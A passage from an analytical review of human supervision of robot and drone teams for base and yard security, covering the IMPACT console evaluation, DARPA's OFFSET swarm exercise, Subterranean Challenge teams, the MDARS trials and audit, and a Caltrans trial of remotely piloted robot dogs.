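Reducing clicks may not reduce mental work. An operator who no longer plots routes by hand may spend the time comparing plans, and in RoboFlag the most successful way of working also raised workload slightly. The same console would be more demanding for a single guard who also had to watch the video, which a separate sensor operator did here.

The evidence on usability is more direct. The eight operators in the main evaluation rated IMPACT higher than the baseline. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, give detailed ratings of the task manager from the team study, on a scale from 1 to 5:

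| Statement | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The overall look and feel is effective | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| The icons are intuitive | 4.04 | 0.81 |
| The tasks have the right priorities | 4.46 | 0.66 |
| It is clear which steps to take | 4.42 | 0.65 |

Half of these 24 people worked with a human teammate and half with a software one. The study was part of Elizabeth Frost's research on how team structure affects a team's work, which she and her colleagues also presented at a NATO symposium, HFM-300, in 2018.

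The ratings are high, but there is no baseline to compare them with, and the same participants had serious complaints. They had to open each task to see how much of it was complete, found it hard to tell which play belonged to which task, and could not see at a glance how the work was divided between teammates. People can evidently like a display that doesn't readily show information a supervisor needs all the time.

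Frost, Ruff and Behymer redesigned the task manager in response. A bar under each icon now shows how many subtasks are complete, each task shares a colour with its plays, and separate columns show who is responsible for what. They had not yet tested the new design against the old one when they published it. The changes are sensible, but they would not fix the early shading if the bar also counts a subtask as complete once the operator calls a play.

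Operators' trust is best judged from their behaviour. The speech recogniser got about 23% of words wrong in the main evaluation, even when operators used phrases it was designed to accept. If errors were independent, it would get a five-word order right only about a quarter of the time. Operators almost never used it to call plays, but they used it for most of their questions to the software, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line soonest.

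This looks like fairly well-calibrated trust, since a misheard question wastes only a few seconds while a misheard order could waste a vehicle's time. The designers suggest it could also be because the mouse was already quick and operators may have needed more training in the spoken commands. Operators can see the recogniser's mistakes at once because the wrong words appear on the screen, but a poor route can look exactly like a good one. Their sensible use of the recogniser therefore doesn't show that they would trust the route planner to the right degree.

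### Borrowing a vehicle from another team

A large base might have several operators, each with their own vehicles. *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams* (Oldham, Ruff and colleagues, 2024) tested displays that let one team request a vehicle from another. In MDARS, a patrol commander could take over a robot on reaching the scene, but the teams in this study were in different places and needed the vehicles for competing tasks.

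The eleven participants had experience with MQ-9 drones, with other unmanned vehicles or in battle management. They completed just over half of their tasks and made few requests for vehicles. Those who made requests said that the displays improved the team's awareness, but that the process would need to be simpler if requests were frequent.

The researchers deliberately gave the teams too few vehicles, so the low completion rate doesn't show that the displays failed. The small number of requests is also hard to interpret, because participants may have been too busy to ask or may have assumed that the other team had nothing to spare. Asking can be slower than using one's own vehicle. If an operator's own robot is 90 seconds from a gate and another team's drone is 40 seconds away, borrowing the drone helps only if the other team agrees within 50 seconds.

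The lender faces a harder decision, because a drone sent to someone else's gate stops watching its own stretch of fence. A request should therefore show what the lender would leave uncovered and for how long. An evaluator could then count how often teams lent a vehicle they needed and how often they refused to lend one they could have spared.

### What the comparison can support

*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the approach supports "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". The main evaluation supports the narrower claim that experienced operators managed those vehicles better with IMPACT than with the baseline.

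The baseline was a fair choice for deciding whether to replace an existing console. But IMPACT added the plays, symbols, suggested tasks and plan comparisons all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them helped, and a site that could afford only one would not know which to buy. Testing IMPACT with one feature removed at a time would help separate their effects, but it would take many more people.

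The missions also suited the plays, because the designers had used the same expert advice to choose the events and to prepare the responses. The operator therefore usually had a suitable button to press. This is reasonable for a base that has studied its own threats, but an unforeseen event has no ready-made play, and that is when a site most needs a human supervisor. The designers answer that IMPACT offers a full range of control, from handing over a whole task to building a play from scratch or steering one vehicle by hand. They would need to test whether a busy operator can switch to manual control quickly enough.

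With only eight people, even with each using both consoles, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. IMPACT's significant results therefore suggest large benefits, but their size is uncertain, and the study could easily have missed smaller drawbacks.

In the first trial, four of the seven volunteers were Air Force security personnel who had defended bases abroad, but only one of the eight participants in the main evaluation had that background. Six of the others had piloted drones and one had operated drone sensors. This difference may matter, since several of the security personnel liked the spoken commands because they resembled their own dispatch calls. Drone crews are used to consoles full of maps and vehicle symbols, so a guard might need more than a day of training to do as well.

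The missions were long and detailed, but every vehicle was simulated. By contrast, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises in which some or all of the vehicles were real.

### Plans that nobody had to refuse

IMPACT's operators had to respond to threats, carry out scheduled checks and answer a commander's questions, but their tasks did not include catching bad plans. The recogniser and touchscreen failed often, but these failures were accidental, and the operator could use the mouse instead. A supervisor who confirmed every plan without reading it could have done well, provided the plans were good.

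*The impact of human-automation collaboration in decentralized multiple unmanned vehicle control* describes automated planners as faster than people at planning routes and sharing out work, but brittle when something unexpected happens. In its human-on-the-loop experiment, people who guided the planners improved performance by up to 50%. The gain came from their knowledge and experience, which an operator who only clicks the tick does not contribute.

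A stricter test appears in the 2017 proceedings of the International Symposium on Aviation Psychology. Pilots directed a reconnaissance drone on missions designed to make its planner fail. In one, the planner avoided a missile site that the pilot knew did not exist. In another, it could not route the drone around a real threat, so the pilot had to intervene. Pilots worked with three versions of the controls: high-level tasks only, high-level tasks plus direct access to the flight path, and both of these plus software that tracked what the pilot was trying to do and gave warnings.

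With high-level tasks only, the drone spent significantly more time heading into danger without the pilot reacting. The version with warnings eliminated one type of error, flying too close to the target. Pilots tended to report less workload with it than with unguided access, but the difference was not statistically significant. At a depot, the equivalent of the false missile site might be an open gate that the software still lists as closed. A guard who can only call plays has to let the robot take a five-minute detour, while one who can edit the route can send it through the gate.

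IMPACT lets its operator edit routes and plans, so it has the controls that this experiment favours. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) calls for further research on two-way communication between operator and software, and on how well the operator can redirect the software during more complex missions.

A version of the main evaluation could test this with little extra effort. At 24 plays an hour, the researchers could make two plans in each mission faulty, for example by sending the only drone watching the north fence to a routine check elsewhere. Eight operators with two missions each would see 32 faulty plans. If they confirmed 28 of them, the tick would be little more than a formality, however good their other scores were. As in the earlier veto test, the researchers would also need to count how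 many sound plans the operators rejected or delayed.

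## Field exercises with live robot teams

IMPACT's vehicles were all simulated. In November 2021, at an army training town at Fort Campbell, one person at a time commanded about 90 real ground robots and drones alongside simulated ones. This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* describes how the commanders of one team, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), did this, and concludes that a single human can supervise such a swarm.

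### One commander and a swarm

The commander worked in an upstairs room beside the launch area, out of sight of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The mission was to collect clues around the buildings, then find and secure a "high-value target". Printed tags stood for the target, the clues, bystanders and enemies. Some tags could disable a vehicle that came close.

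Many of the orders came from a plan that the team had written beforehand, which the commander released one phase at a time. For anything else, the commander called a "tactic", which works much like a play. The commander could point at a building and choose "Surveil", and the software could pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The commander could also name a group or select vehicles one by one. The commander was therefore in the loop when starting a tactic. While the vehicles carried it out, the commander was on the loop and could stop them, nudge them or call them back.

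The figure of 100 robots counts the different vehicles used during a shift, not vehicles moving at the same moment. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift. Only one shift had both workload data and well over 100 real vehicles ready to go, and it had two commanders. An earlier exercise used up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots, but without these workload measurements.

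### Workload from heartbeats and speech

The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers did not measure visual workload, although one commander considered it the largest part of the job. In place of a measurement, they used an average value from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft.

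The score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates. This is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 15:00 (in a hotel, because of rain) | First | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13 Nov | First | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 Nov | Second | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | Second | 118 planned, 81 later | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
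| 18 Nov, 10:00 | Second | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | Both (only the first measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The number of vehicles accounts for little of the difference in overload between shifts. The shift with the highest share of overload had 26 virtual vehicles and no real ones, and a shift with 27 real vehicles had about the same share as one with 74.

The commander's goals seem to have mattered more. On 16 November, the team wanted to keep as many vehicles as possible moving in front of distinguished visitors, and 16% of the estimates during the visit were in overload. The highest score of the exercise came when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were blocked, and whether the ones flying back had finished their jobs or been disabled. This fits Olsen and Goodrich's view that the need to understand a robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out. The longest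 unbroken overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day during network failures, when the commander had hardly any working vehicles to supervise.

The estimates can be too high or too low. Because visual workload is given a fixed value, they miss the moments when the commander had too much to look at. Stress raises the heart rate, so the software sometimes estimated very high physical workload for a person who was barely exerting themselves. It also rated a commander who was waiting for a colleague to launch the plan at about 36, well inside the normal range. None of the 12,181 estimates fell low enough to count as underload, so the data provide little evidence of whether the method could detect a bored guard.

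### What two trained developers can show

Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, had helped build the system, and used the headset interface for three to eight hours a week. Two such people are enough to show that someone can do the job, but not how many guards could learn it. Even if a site picked two guards at random and both succeeded, the true success rate among its guards could plausibly be as low as 22%, because at that rate both would succeed about 5% of the time. The thousands of workload estimates don't help with this, since they all come from the same two commanders.

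The evaluation measured workload, not the share of planted objects that the swarm missed. The cameras could easily recognise the tags, and the commanders had no live video to interpret. The researchers expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload, and a guard would need video to tell a thief from a lost driver. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can send out and redirect a large swarm with a prepared plan, but much weaker evidence about how well that person could assess alarms.

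In interviews, both commanders complained about having to select vehicles individually. One felt "red lined" when the software's automatic choice wasn't trustworthy. In an early mixed shift, the software had assigned both real and virtual drones, so this commander had to pick only virtual ones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew there.

A pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point, presented in 2025, compared group and individual commands with more people, though its four robots were simulated. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had 22 cadets, staff and faculty move the robots across a field in a wedge formation. Participants placed either a waypoint for each robot or one for the whole group. They answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly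 with group commands and 88% with individual commands, a significant difference. The formation score also rose with group commands, from 9.5 to 12 out of 12, but this was bound to happen because the software kept the formation itself.

Workload on NASA-TLX did not differ significantly. The mission was a straight-line movement of about four minutes, so there may have been too little work for group commands to reduce. Aldridge and colleagues asked their yes-or-no questions aloud every 30 seconds without freezing the screen. This resembles radio traffic, but a participant could get half the answers right by guessing.

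On the last afternoon at Fort Campbell, two commanders shared the swarm by splitting their part of the town into east and west. One said this lowered the workload. The other said it raised the workload, because of the extra talk and because it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. The team had workload data only for the first commander.

### Sixteen search missions, with and without steering

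The exercise at Fort Campbell had no runs without a commander, so it cannot show how much the commander contributed. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared runs with and without a person, using real robots. They adapted DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks, ropes and mannequins. A team scores a point when it identifies an object correctly and reports its position to within 5 metres.

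Four of the 16 missions were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor test site in Brisbane, each with three or four robots and 16 objects. In six of these, the operator could redirect or steer the robots. In the other six, the robots chose where to go and the operator could only confirm the objects they reported. The term "full autonomy" slightly overstates the second condition, since a person still assessed every detection.

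| Six missions in each condition | Operator could steer | Operator could only confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

The operators added nine objects while steering by joystick for about two minutes per mission. Most of the time, they set priorities, such as by marking an area to explore first, and let the robots drive themselves. Their help mattered most when the robots got into difficulty. On one course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap that held the robots back when they worked alone, and an operator got them past it. In routine conditions, scores were similar with and without an operator.

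The most worrying result for a security manager is in the last row of the table, where operators who could steer took 35 seconds longer to look at what the robots had found. Delay mattered little in this search, and the operators weren't trying to minimise it. At a fence, even the shorter wait would be too long, since the robot in the earlier example reached the cleaner after 40 seconds.

The operators reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could steer the robots. One found the autonomous runs less stressful but more frustrating, because they wanted to intervene and help. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted the robots more. One recalled that taking over during a cave run had made robots roll and damaged them. An operator also suspected that a bad mood had made them intervene more often.

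It is hard to say whether this extra trust was well calibrated, because it came from watching the robots do well on one site. In the four cave runs, the robots and their operators had found only 16 of 44 objects. The experiment also used just two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, and the run with steering always came first. By the second run on a course, an operator had already seen where many of the objects were and could have confirmed them more quickly as a result.

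### A team that gave control back to the supervisor

The University of Colorado's Team MARBLE entered the Subterranean Challenge planning to give its human supervisor very little to do. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team changed its mind after the first event, held in mine tunnels. The supervisor noticed there that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or places, and the rigid reporting process made these errors hard to correct.

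Over four runs, the team scored 17 objects and filed 7 false reports. Eight of the 17 first appeared in the wrong place on the map because the robots had measured their direction slightly wrong at the entrance. The supervisor had to move those reports before they scored, so without a person the team would have had 9 points instead of 17. A patrol robot with the same fault could identify an intruder correctly but send the guards to the wrong stretch of fence.

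The team then let the supervisor edit reports, choose a robot's destination and drive it by joystick. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the final in September 2021, where the team came third with 18 points. The team brought only four robots, partly so that one supervisor could keep up with them.

Biggie and colleagues report that the supervisor spent 18 minutes of the hour steering robots by hand and that launching them took about three more, though they count five interventions and call the human input minimal. In one intervention, the supervisor spent ten minutes guiding a robot through fog that it could not plan a route through. That intervention and an early push into a narrow cave passage led to eight of the team's 18 points.

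The supervisor also spotted five scoring objects that the software had missed, using video from the robots that the team hadn't originally planned to send. But the robots passed six other objects that nobody reported, and Biggie and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the supervisor's excess workload. Since ten minutes of steering through fog counts as only one intervention, evaluators should also count the minutes of attention the supervisor gives the robots.

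The winning team began with the opposite approach. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the team's human started as an "operator" who told each robot where to go and how, and gradually became a "supervisor" who coordinated the group. Both teams ended up with robots that explored on their own and a person who could redirect them when necessary.

### Launches, lost links and breakdowns

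At Fort Campbell, virtual vehicles carried out the orders they received, but real ones got in each other's way over the launch area, failed to take off or lost contact. In gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, some of the older drones fell, and the commander had to recall the rest while the display was only just starting to work again.

The mobile network caused the most trouble. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle and the software that relayed orders. On 17 November, such problems took up most of the first hour and a half. At other times the link worked but was slow, so the map showed where vehicles had been half a minute earlier. One commander said, "We were flying blind." A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres in 30 seconds, so a guard could send help to the wrong place. A console should show how old each position is.

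The underground teams had similar problems on a smaller scale. Team MARBLE's supervisor tried to drive a robot down a staircase and failed because the radio link kept dropping. Two of the team's four robots also broke down within three minutes of each other, one from a hardware fault and one after slipping on a rock, which left only two working robots with 20 minutes to go. Similar losses would leave much of a perimeter uncovered if the plan needed every robot.

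### The people outside the ratio

The description "one operator and 100 robots" omits most of the people involved in the Fort Campbell exercise. Others laid out the vehicles, set up their dispatch software, swapped drone batteries and served as safety spotters around the site. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to re-enable drones that the game had disabled. A colleague often told the commander which building to search next, and the experimenter relayed radio messages.

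Swapping batteries alone could require a crew. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. If 80 of them were kept flying, with a battery change every 15 minutes, they would need 320 fresh batteries an hour. At one minute per swap, that is full-time work for more than five people.

In the 12 runs on the Brisbane test site, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, so a mission with three robots needed at least four people. The observers also affected the workload measurements. One operator said they didn't concentrate much on the robots' safety because they knew other people were watching, so the console would probably have been more tiring to use without the observers. In the Subterranean Challenge final, the rules allowed only one person to supervise the robots, but five to set them up at the entrance.

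A working site wouldn't need all of these people. The person with the Bluetooth device was part of the exercise scenario, and many of the spotters were there because the robots were prototypes. Docking stations can recharge patrol robots without human help, but somebody still has to clean lenses, replace worn parts and free robots stuck in mud.

A site could account for this work by dividing robot-hours by all the hours people spend on the robots. Eight robots on an eight-hour shift provide 64 robot-hours. If the site counts only its one supervisor, the ratio is eight to one. If each robot also needs half an hour of a technician's time per shift, human work totals 12 hours and the ratio falls to about five to one.

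## Security robots on working sites

On a working site, robots have to keep running after the engineers leave, and the people who supervise them often have other duties. Two trials under these conditions are documented in detail: one in a warehouse at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama in 1998, and one in a state vehicle yard in San Bernardino, California, in 2024.

### Anniston: two robots and two hours of training

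The Anniston trial used the indoor version of MDARS, whose designers wanted the console to alert the guard only to exceptions. The trial ran from March to October 1998, after 13 months of preparation. Engineers first controlled a single robot from a trailer beside the warehouse. They later added a second console in a guard post and a second robot as a backup. Laird and colleagues, who helped develop the system, explain that earlier projects had given guards unfinished robots and often permanently lost the guards' goodwill.

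The guards got about two hours of training, including some practice at the console. Their supervisors got three hours, on material that Laird and colleagues think needed about two weeks. Some guards used the system more than others, and some refused to run it at all. The reasons are unclear, but poor training, distrust, or worry about jobs could explain the refusals.

The map on the console showed only the floor plan of the warehouse, and during the training sessions the guards said they didn't know exactly where that building was. The engineers added the surrounding buildings and an arrow pointing north. Without them, a guard could have sent a patrol the wrong way even when he knew a robot's position to within a few feet.

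The robots navigated by measuring their distance from walls, crates and reflective strips, so ordinary warehouse work caused navigation errors. When workers left some crates up to a foot further from the aisle than usual, a robot steered towards them to correct its position, then treated the next crates as obstacles. A forklift that knocked a column five inches out of place caused similar errors. Cracks in the floor shook the safety bumper hard enough to trigger an emergency stop, and somebody at the console had to press Resume. A guard would get calls like these no matter how well the robots recognised intruders.

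After several months of reliable operation, one robot began to report intruders "with a high degree of certainty" when nobody was there. The engineers found that dust from worn electrical brushes was short-circuiting a circuit board under the spinning sensors. These were false alarms in the strict sense. The robot's certainty depended on its sensor readings, so a high percentage did not rule out a sensor fault. Guards who had learned to take high percentages seriously would have been misled the most.

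Besides the scheduling fault that left both robots at their chargers, two other incidents caused missed patrols. In each, a guard took control of a charging robot and pressed Halt, for reasons nobody could explain. This stopped the program that checks whether the battery is full. The robot went on charging, but the system still listed its battery as low and never sent it out again. Pressing Resume would have fixed the problem, but a guard with two hours of training was unlikely to know that. The engineers proposed disabling Halt while a robot is charging. A more general remedy would be for the console to show when a robot is waiting for someone to release it.

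Robots got lost only three times after the engineers handed the system over to the guards. In two of these cases, workers had left clutter in the robot's path. In the third, a storm cut the power for so long that the robot's battery died. Three failures in several months is far below the limit of one per robot per shift. However, Laird and colleagues don't report how many hours the robots patrolled, and the count would also be low if guards refused to run them.

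The robots also had little chance of encountering a thief. While the engineers ran the system from the trailer, one robot patrolled during working hours and stayed on its charger at night, when the warehouse's fixed motion sensors were on. The second robot later made continuous weekend patrols possible.

In seven major demonstrations for visiting officials, one console controlled four robots, two of them simulated. Simulated robots are a fair test of whether the software can keep track of four machines. But they don't get a wheel stuck in a crack or fill with brush dust, so they are weak evidence of how much work four real robots would give a guard. Laird and colleagues report no response times for the guards and no test with planted intruders, so the trial is better evidence of what goes wrong in a warehouse than of how well guards supervise robots.

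### The auditors' report on MDARS

The Anniston trial ended in November 1998 for what Laird and colleagues call "programmatic reasons". Development of the indoor robot continued until 2003, when Cybermotion, which made its base vehicle, closed. The Army then suspended the indoor programme without formally ending it.

A congressman asked for an audit after a member of the public alleged that the Army had wasted money on a programme designed to fail. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Concerning the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System Program* (2006) found the allegation partly justified, but found no evidence that anybody had wanted the programme to fail. The main development contract had grown from $1.7 million to about $4 million over nearly four years. The Army had signed it without a backup plan, although Cybermotion was financially unstable and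 did not want to work with the main contractor, General Dynamics.

The Army objected that the auditors had shown poor management at most. In its view, proving waste required specific cases in which officials had spent money knowing the work would fail or serve no useful purpose. This definition is so narrow that it would excuse almost any loss caused by bad planning. The auditors' case about the missing backup plan is convincing, but it concerns purchasing, not whether a guard can supervise robots.

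A large part of the case for building the indoor robots was that they would save money on guards. Nobody could work out whether they would have, because the programme office could not produce complete cost records.

The audit also gives test results. The Navy, which had developed the control software, ran the Anniston trial, for which the audit lists only "minor navigation problems". In 2001, the Army's Operational Test Command tested the robots with users and found that they did not meet the requirements for docking, charging and detecting obstacles. Cybermotion had replaced the robot with a newer model between the two tests, and General Dynamics reported that docking had worked before the change. The difference in results is therefore not clear evidence that the Navy had been too lenient.

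### Outdoor patrols in Nevada

The outdoor version lasted longer. From October 2004, four of its vehicles patrolled Hawthorne Army Depot in Nevada, controlled by the depot itself, while the Army evaluated them. Early observations were favourable and suggested that the vehicles might reduce the number of guards needed for routine tasks.

In 2010, the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, began using robotic patrol vehicles in remote areas. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's press release *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010), a robot patrolled by itself and needed its operator only to assess what it found. The guards had "extensive" training in starting and postponing patrols, driving the vehicle manually and talking to people through it.

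NNSA forecast that the robots would save $6 million on towers, cameras, lights and cables, and $1 million a year on guards and maintenance. The Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology* dates the first robot's successful operation from 30 September 2010, four days before the press release. The $6 million is a saving only if the site would otherwise have built the towers.

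One of the robot's first reported encounters was with a herd of antelope. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government introduces surveillance robots* (2010) quotes a security engineer at the site, who said that the robot mistook the animals for humans "and then ran up there and challenged them". The nuisance alarm did no harm, but the engineer's description doesn't make clear whether the robot or an operator decided to challenge them. If an operator had looked at the video first, the mistake was the operator's. If the robot acted by itself, it was confronting what it took to be people without approval, and its operator was on the loop for challenges as well as patrolling.

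In January 2014, the Marine Corps examined the same vehicle at its base in Twentynine Palms, California, but had not adopted it for regular use. *Combat Center Marines' first look at unmanned security vehicle* (Azimi, 2014) quotes the project manager as saying the operator "doesn't have to be sitting at the control station". The robot notifies the operator, who can come back and decide what to do.

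This arrangement makes better use of the operator's time, but it weakens the veto. In the earlier example of the cleaner, even a supervisor already at the desk had only 9 seconds to spare, so an operator who had to walk back from the next room would probably be too late. The arrangement is safer if the robot stops and waits until the operator returns.

### Two robot dogs in San Bernardino

The most detailed independent evidence on a current commercial service comes from *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards*, by Delshad Sisi and Linke (2025) of the University of California, Davis. They evaluated the service for Caltrans, California's transport department. Catalytic converter thefts from Caltrans vehicles had cost more than $4 million in total.

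The trial ran from 8 March to 8 September 2024 at a repair yard called Shop 8. Asylon Robotics, a US security company, supplied two four-legged robots and two outdoor charging stations. The service covered 112 hours a week, from five in the evening until five in the morning on weekdays and all weekend. Each robot was meant to patrol for about half an hour, then charge for half an hour while the other patrolled.

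Operators at Asylon's remote centre steered the robots on every patrol, watched the video and decided what to report. They were driving the robots rather than supervising autonomous ones. A robot that needs constant steering has a neglect time of zero, so the basic fan-out formula gives one robot per person. The trial is a good test of remote operation and of how operators judge what they see, but it provides little evidence about how many self-driving robots one person could watch.

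Delshad Sisi and Linke see advantages in human pilots, who can concentrate on weak points and vary their routes. The main disadvantage is that patrols depend on somebody being present and alert all night.

### How often nobody was patrolling

The researchers analysed the patrol records from May onwards, leaving out the first weeks to be fair to Asylon. On an average weekday night, there were 10.8 periods with no robot on patrol, lasting 17.6 minutes each. These gaps totalled 190 minutes, or 30% of the ten and a half hours they analysed.

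| | Weekday night | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| One robot on patrol | 14.8 × 24.6 = 364 min | 64.5 × 24.9 = 1,606 min |
| Both robots on patrol | 3.4 × 4.7 = 16 min | 13.0 × 4.8 = 62 min |
| No robot on patrol | 10.8 × 17.6 = 190 min | 44.6 × 21.0 = 937 min |
| Length of the period analysed | 630 min | 3,510 min |
| Idle share of the whole period | 30% | 27% |
| Idle share of the time in the first three rows | 33% | 36% |

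The first three rows do not account for about an hour of each weekday night and 15 hours of each weekend. If the robots were also idle then, the idle share would be 40% on weekdays and 52% at weekends.

Gaps of up to ten minutes are normal when one robot takes over from the other. Gaps of more than half an hour mean the operators missed a whole patrol, and some lasted several hours. Asylon attributed some of the longer gaps to rain, which can damage the robots. Delshad Sisi and Linke conclude that weather and technical faults cannot explain all of them and that human error played a part.

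An average gap of 17.6 minutes also understates the risk. A thief who comes at a random idle moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. On average, at least 8.8 minutes of the gap would remain, and much more if a few gaps last hours. Even when a robot was out, it could see only part of the yard.

These figures exclude breakdowns. Two power cuts stopped both robots, the first for 80 hours over a holiday weekend and the second for 56 hours two weeks later. Each time, one robot was stranded in the yard and the other was stuck inside its charging station, which cannot open without electricity. Asylon's staff had no access to the yard outside working hours, so the robots stayed where they were until Caltrans employees returned. An operator also steered a robot into a bush and broke its camera, which put the robot out of action for 72 hours.

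Software that starts patrols automatically could prevent many of the gaps caused by operators, but not necessarily all of them, as the scheduling fault at Anniston shows. An alert that no robot is patrolling should therefore go to the customer as well as to the company that missed the patrol.

### The simulated break-in

On 22 August 2024, the researchers staged a break-in to see whether Asylon's operators would call the police. A yard employee played the intruder. The California Highway Patrol knew about the exercise and was ready to send officers.

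A robot was meant to find the man during the nine o'clock patrol, but the operators skipped it. No robot went out between 8:50 and 9:35. When one did, a nearby firework distracted its operator for about a minute. The man, who had been waiting in the yard for more than 45 minutes, stepped in front of the robot and began opening toolboxes on a truck.

The operator followed the man for ten minutes. When the first robot had to charge, the operators sent out the second and kept watching until he left at about 10:09. They never called the police. Within an hour, they emailed Caltrans to say they had taken him for an employee. He wore a badge, made no attempt to hide, closed the toolboxes again and took nothing. He also filmed the robot and appeared to put the lock back on the gate.

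The operators were right that he was an employee, which makes the exercise hard to score. A real thief might have hidden or broken something, and the operators might then have called the police. But a thief could also buy a badge and act calmly. The exercise didn't test whether the robot could find an intruder, because the man walked up to it.

The video was only 720p and had a low data rate, so distant people were unclear. The robots had no loudspeaker at the time, so the operators could not ask the man who he was, unlike the supervisor at the invented depot, who questioned the figure at the fence.

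The written procedure was also ambiguous. It told operators to call the police about confirmed or strongly suspected intruders, and to send an email about people who were probably staff. After the exercise, the researchers added a rule that operators must treat any suspicious person inside the yard after 8 p.m. as an intruder and call the police immediately.

This rule is clearer, but it makes operators more willing to label someone an intruder without making them better at recognising intruders. If one employee a fortnight stayed after eight, the police could get 13 unnecessary calls in six months. The yard had no confirmed break-ins during the six-month trial. Caltrans might still accept those calls, because missing a thief can be expensive. But the police might start responding more slowly, as guards do when most alarms have harmless causes.

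The new wording also keeps part of the old problem. It still applies to a "suspicious" person, and the procedure for harmless events still includes people seen in the late evening who seem to be staff. An employee with a badge at half past nine could fit both descriptions. There was no time to repeat the exercise, so the new rule remained untested.

The procedure also requires operators to hide the robots or send them back to their stations once an intruder is confirmed, so that nobody damages or steals them. According to the procedure, the operators may then see nothing for 5 to 15 minutes while the police are on their way. This protects an expensive machine but takes away the video when the police need it most. A better compromise would be for the robot to retreat to a safe distance and keep its camera on the intruder.

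The exercise was worth doing despite its flaws. Asylon had been sending weekly reports, but it was the skipped patrol that led the researchers to examine the gaps more closely. A better version would send in a stranger without a badge, at a time nobody at the remote centre could predict. The evaluators would record when the stranger entered, when the operator first saw them and when the police got the call.

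### Costs, thefts and three opinions

In six months, the operators reported 34 security events:

| Event | Times reported |
|---|---|
| Unsecured gate | 13 |
| Damaged fence | 10 |
| Unsecured equipment or goods | 5 |
| Unsecured vehicle | 3 |
| Suspicious person | 3 |

The three people were the man in the exercise, an employee who had arrived early and someone outside the fence who stared at the robot and then walked away. The records list durations for 3,349 patrols, so the operators reported about one event for every 98 patrols and one suspicious person for every 1,116. These counts may be too low, because during the first three months Asylon stopped telling the yard about gates that staff repeatedly left unlocked, and the researchers had to remind it to report every case.

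Shop 8 had four confirmed thefts or acts of vandalism in the five months before the trial and none during its six months. If the incidents were independent and equally likely in every month, the chance that all four would fall in the first five of the eleven months is (5/11)⁴, or about 4%. That suggests the trial had an effect, but independence is doubtful because thieves return to places they know, and one of the vehicles had apparently been broken into a few months earlier.

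There was also no similar yard without robots for comparison. Thefts may have fallen across the area or moved to another Caltrans yard. Even if the robots deterred thieves, this would not show that their operators were doing a good job, since a thief outside the fence cannot tell whether anybody is watching the video.

The robots cost about $142,000 for six months, or $284,000 a year at the same rate, although longer contracts are cheaper. Their contract covered 112 hours a week. A human guard at Shop 8 cost $110,000 a year. If the guard worked 40 hours a week, covering 112 hours would take 2.8 guards and cost $308,000 a year, about the same as the robots. This comparison is rough because Delshad Sisi and Linke don't give the guard's hours.

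Savings on repairs alone could not justify the cost of the robots. Repairs after thefts and vandalism averaged about $56,000 a year from 2020 to 2023, a figure that includes some vehicles damaged elsewhere. At the trial's price, the robots cost five times that amount. Delshad Sisi and Linke suggest that cutting repair costs to a half or a third could justify spending the savings on security contracts. That would free at most about $38,000 a year, so robots would have to replace guards or prevent other kinds of damage to justify their cost.

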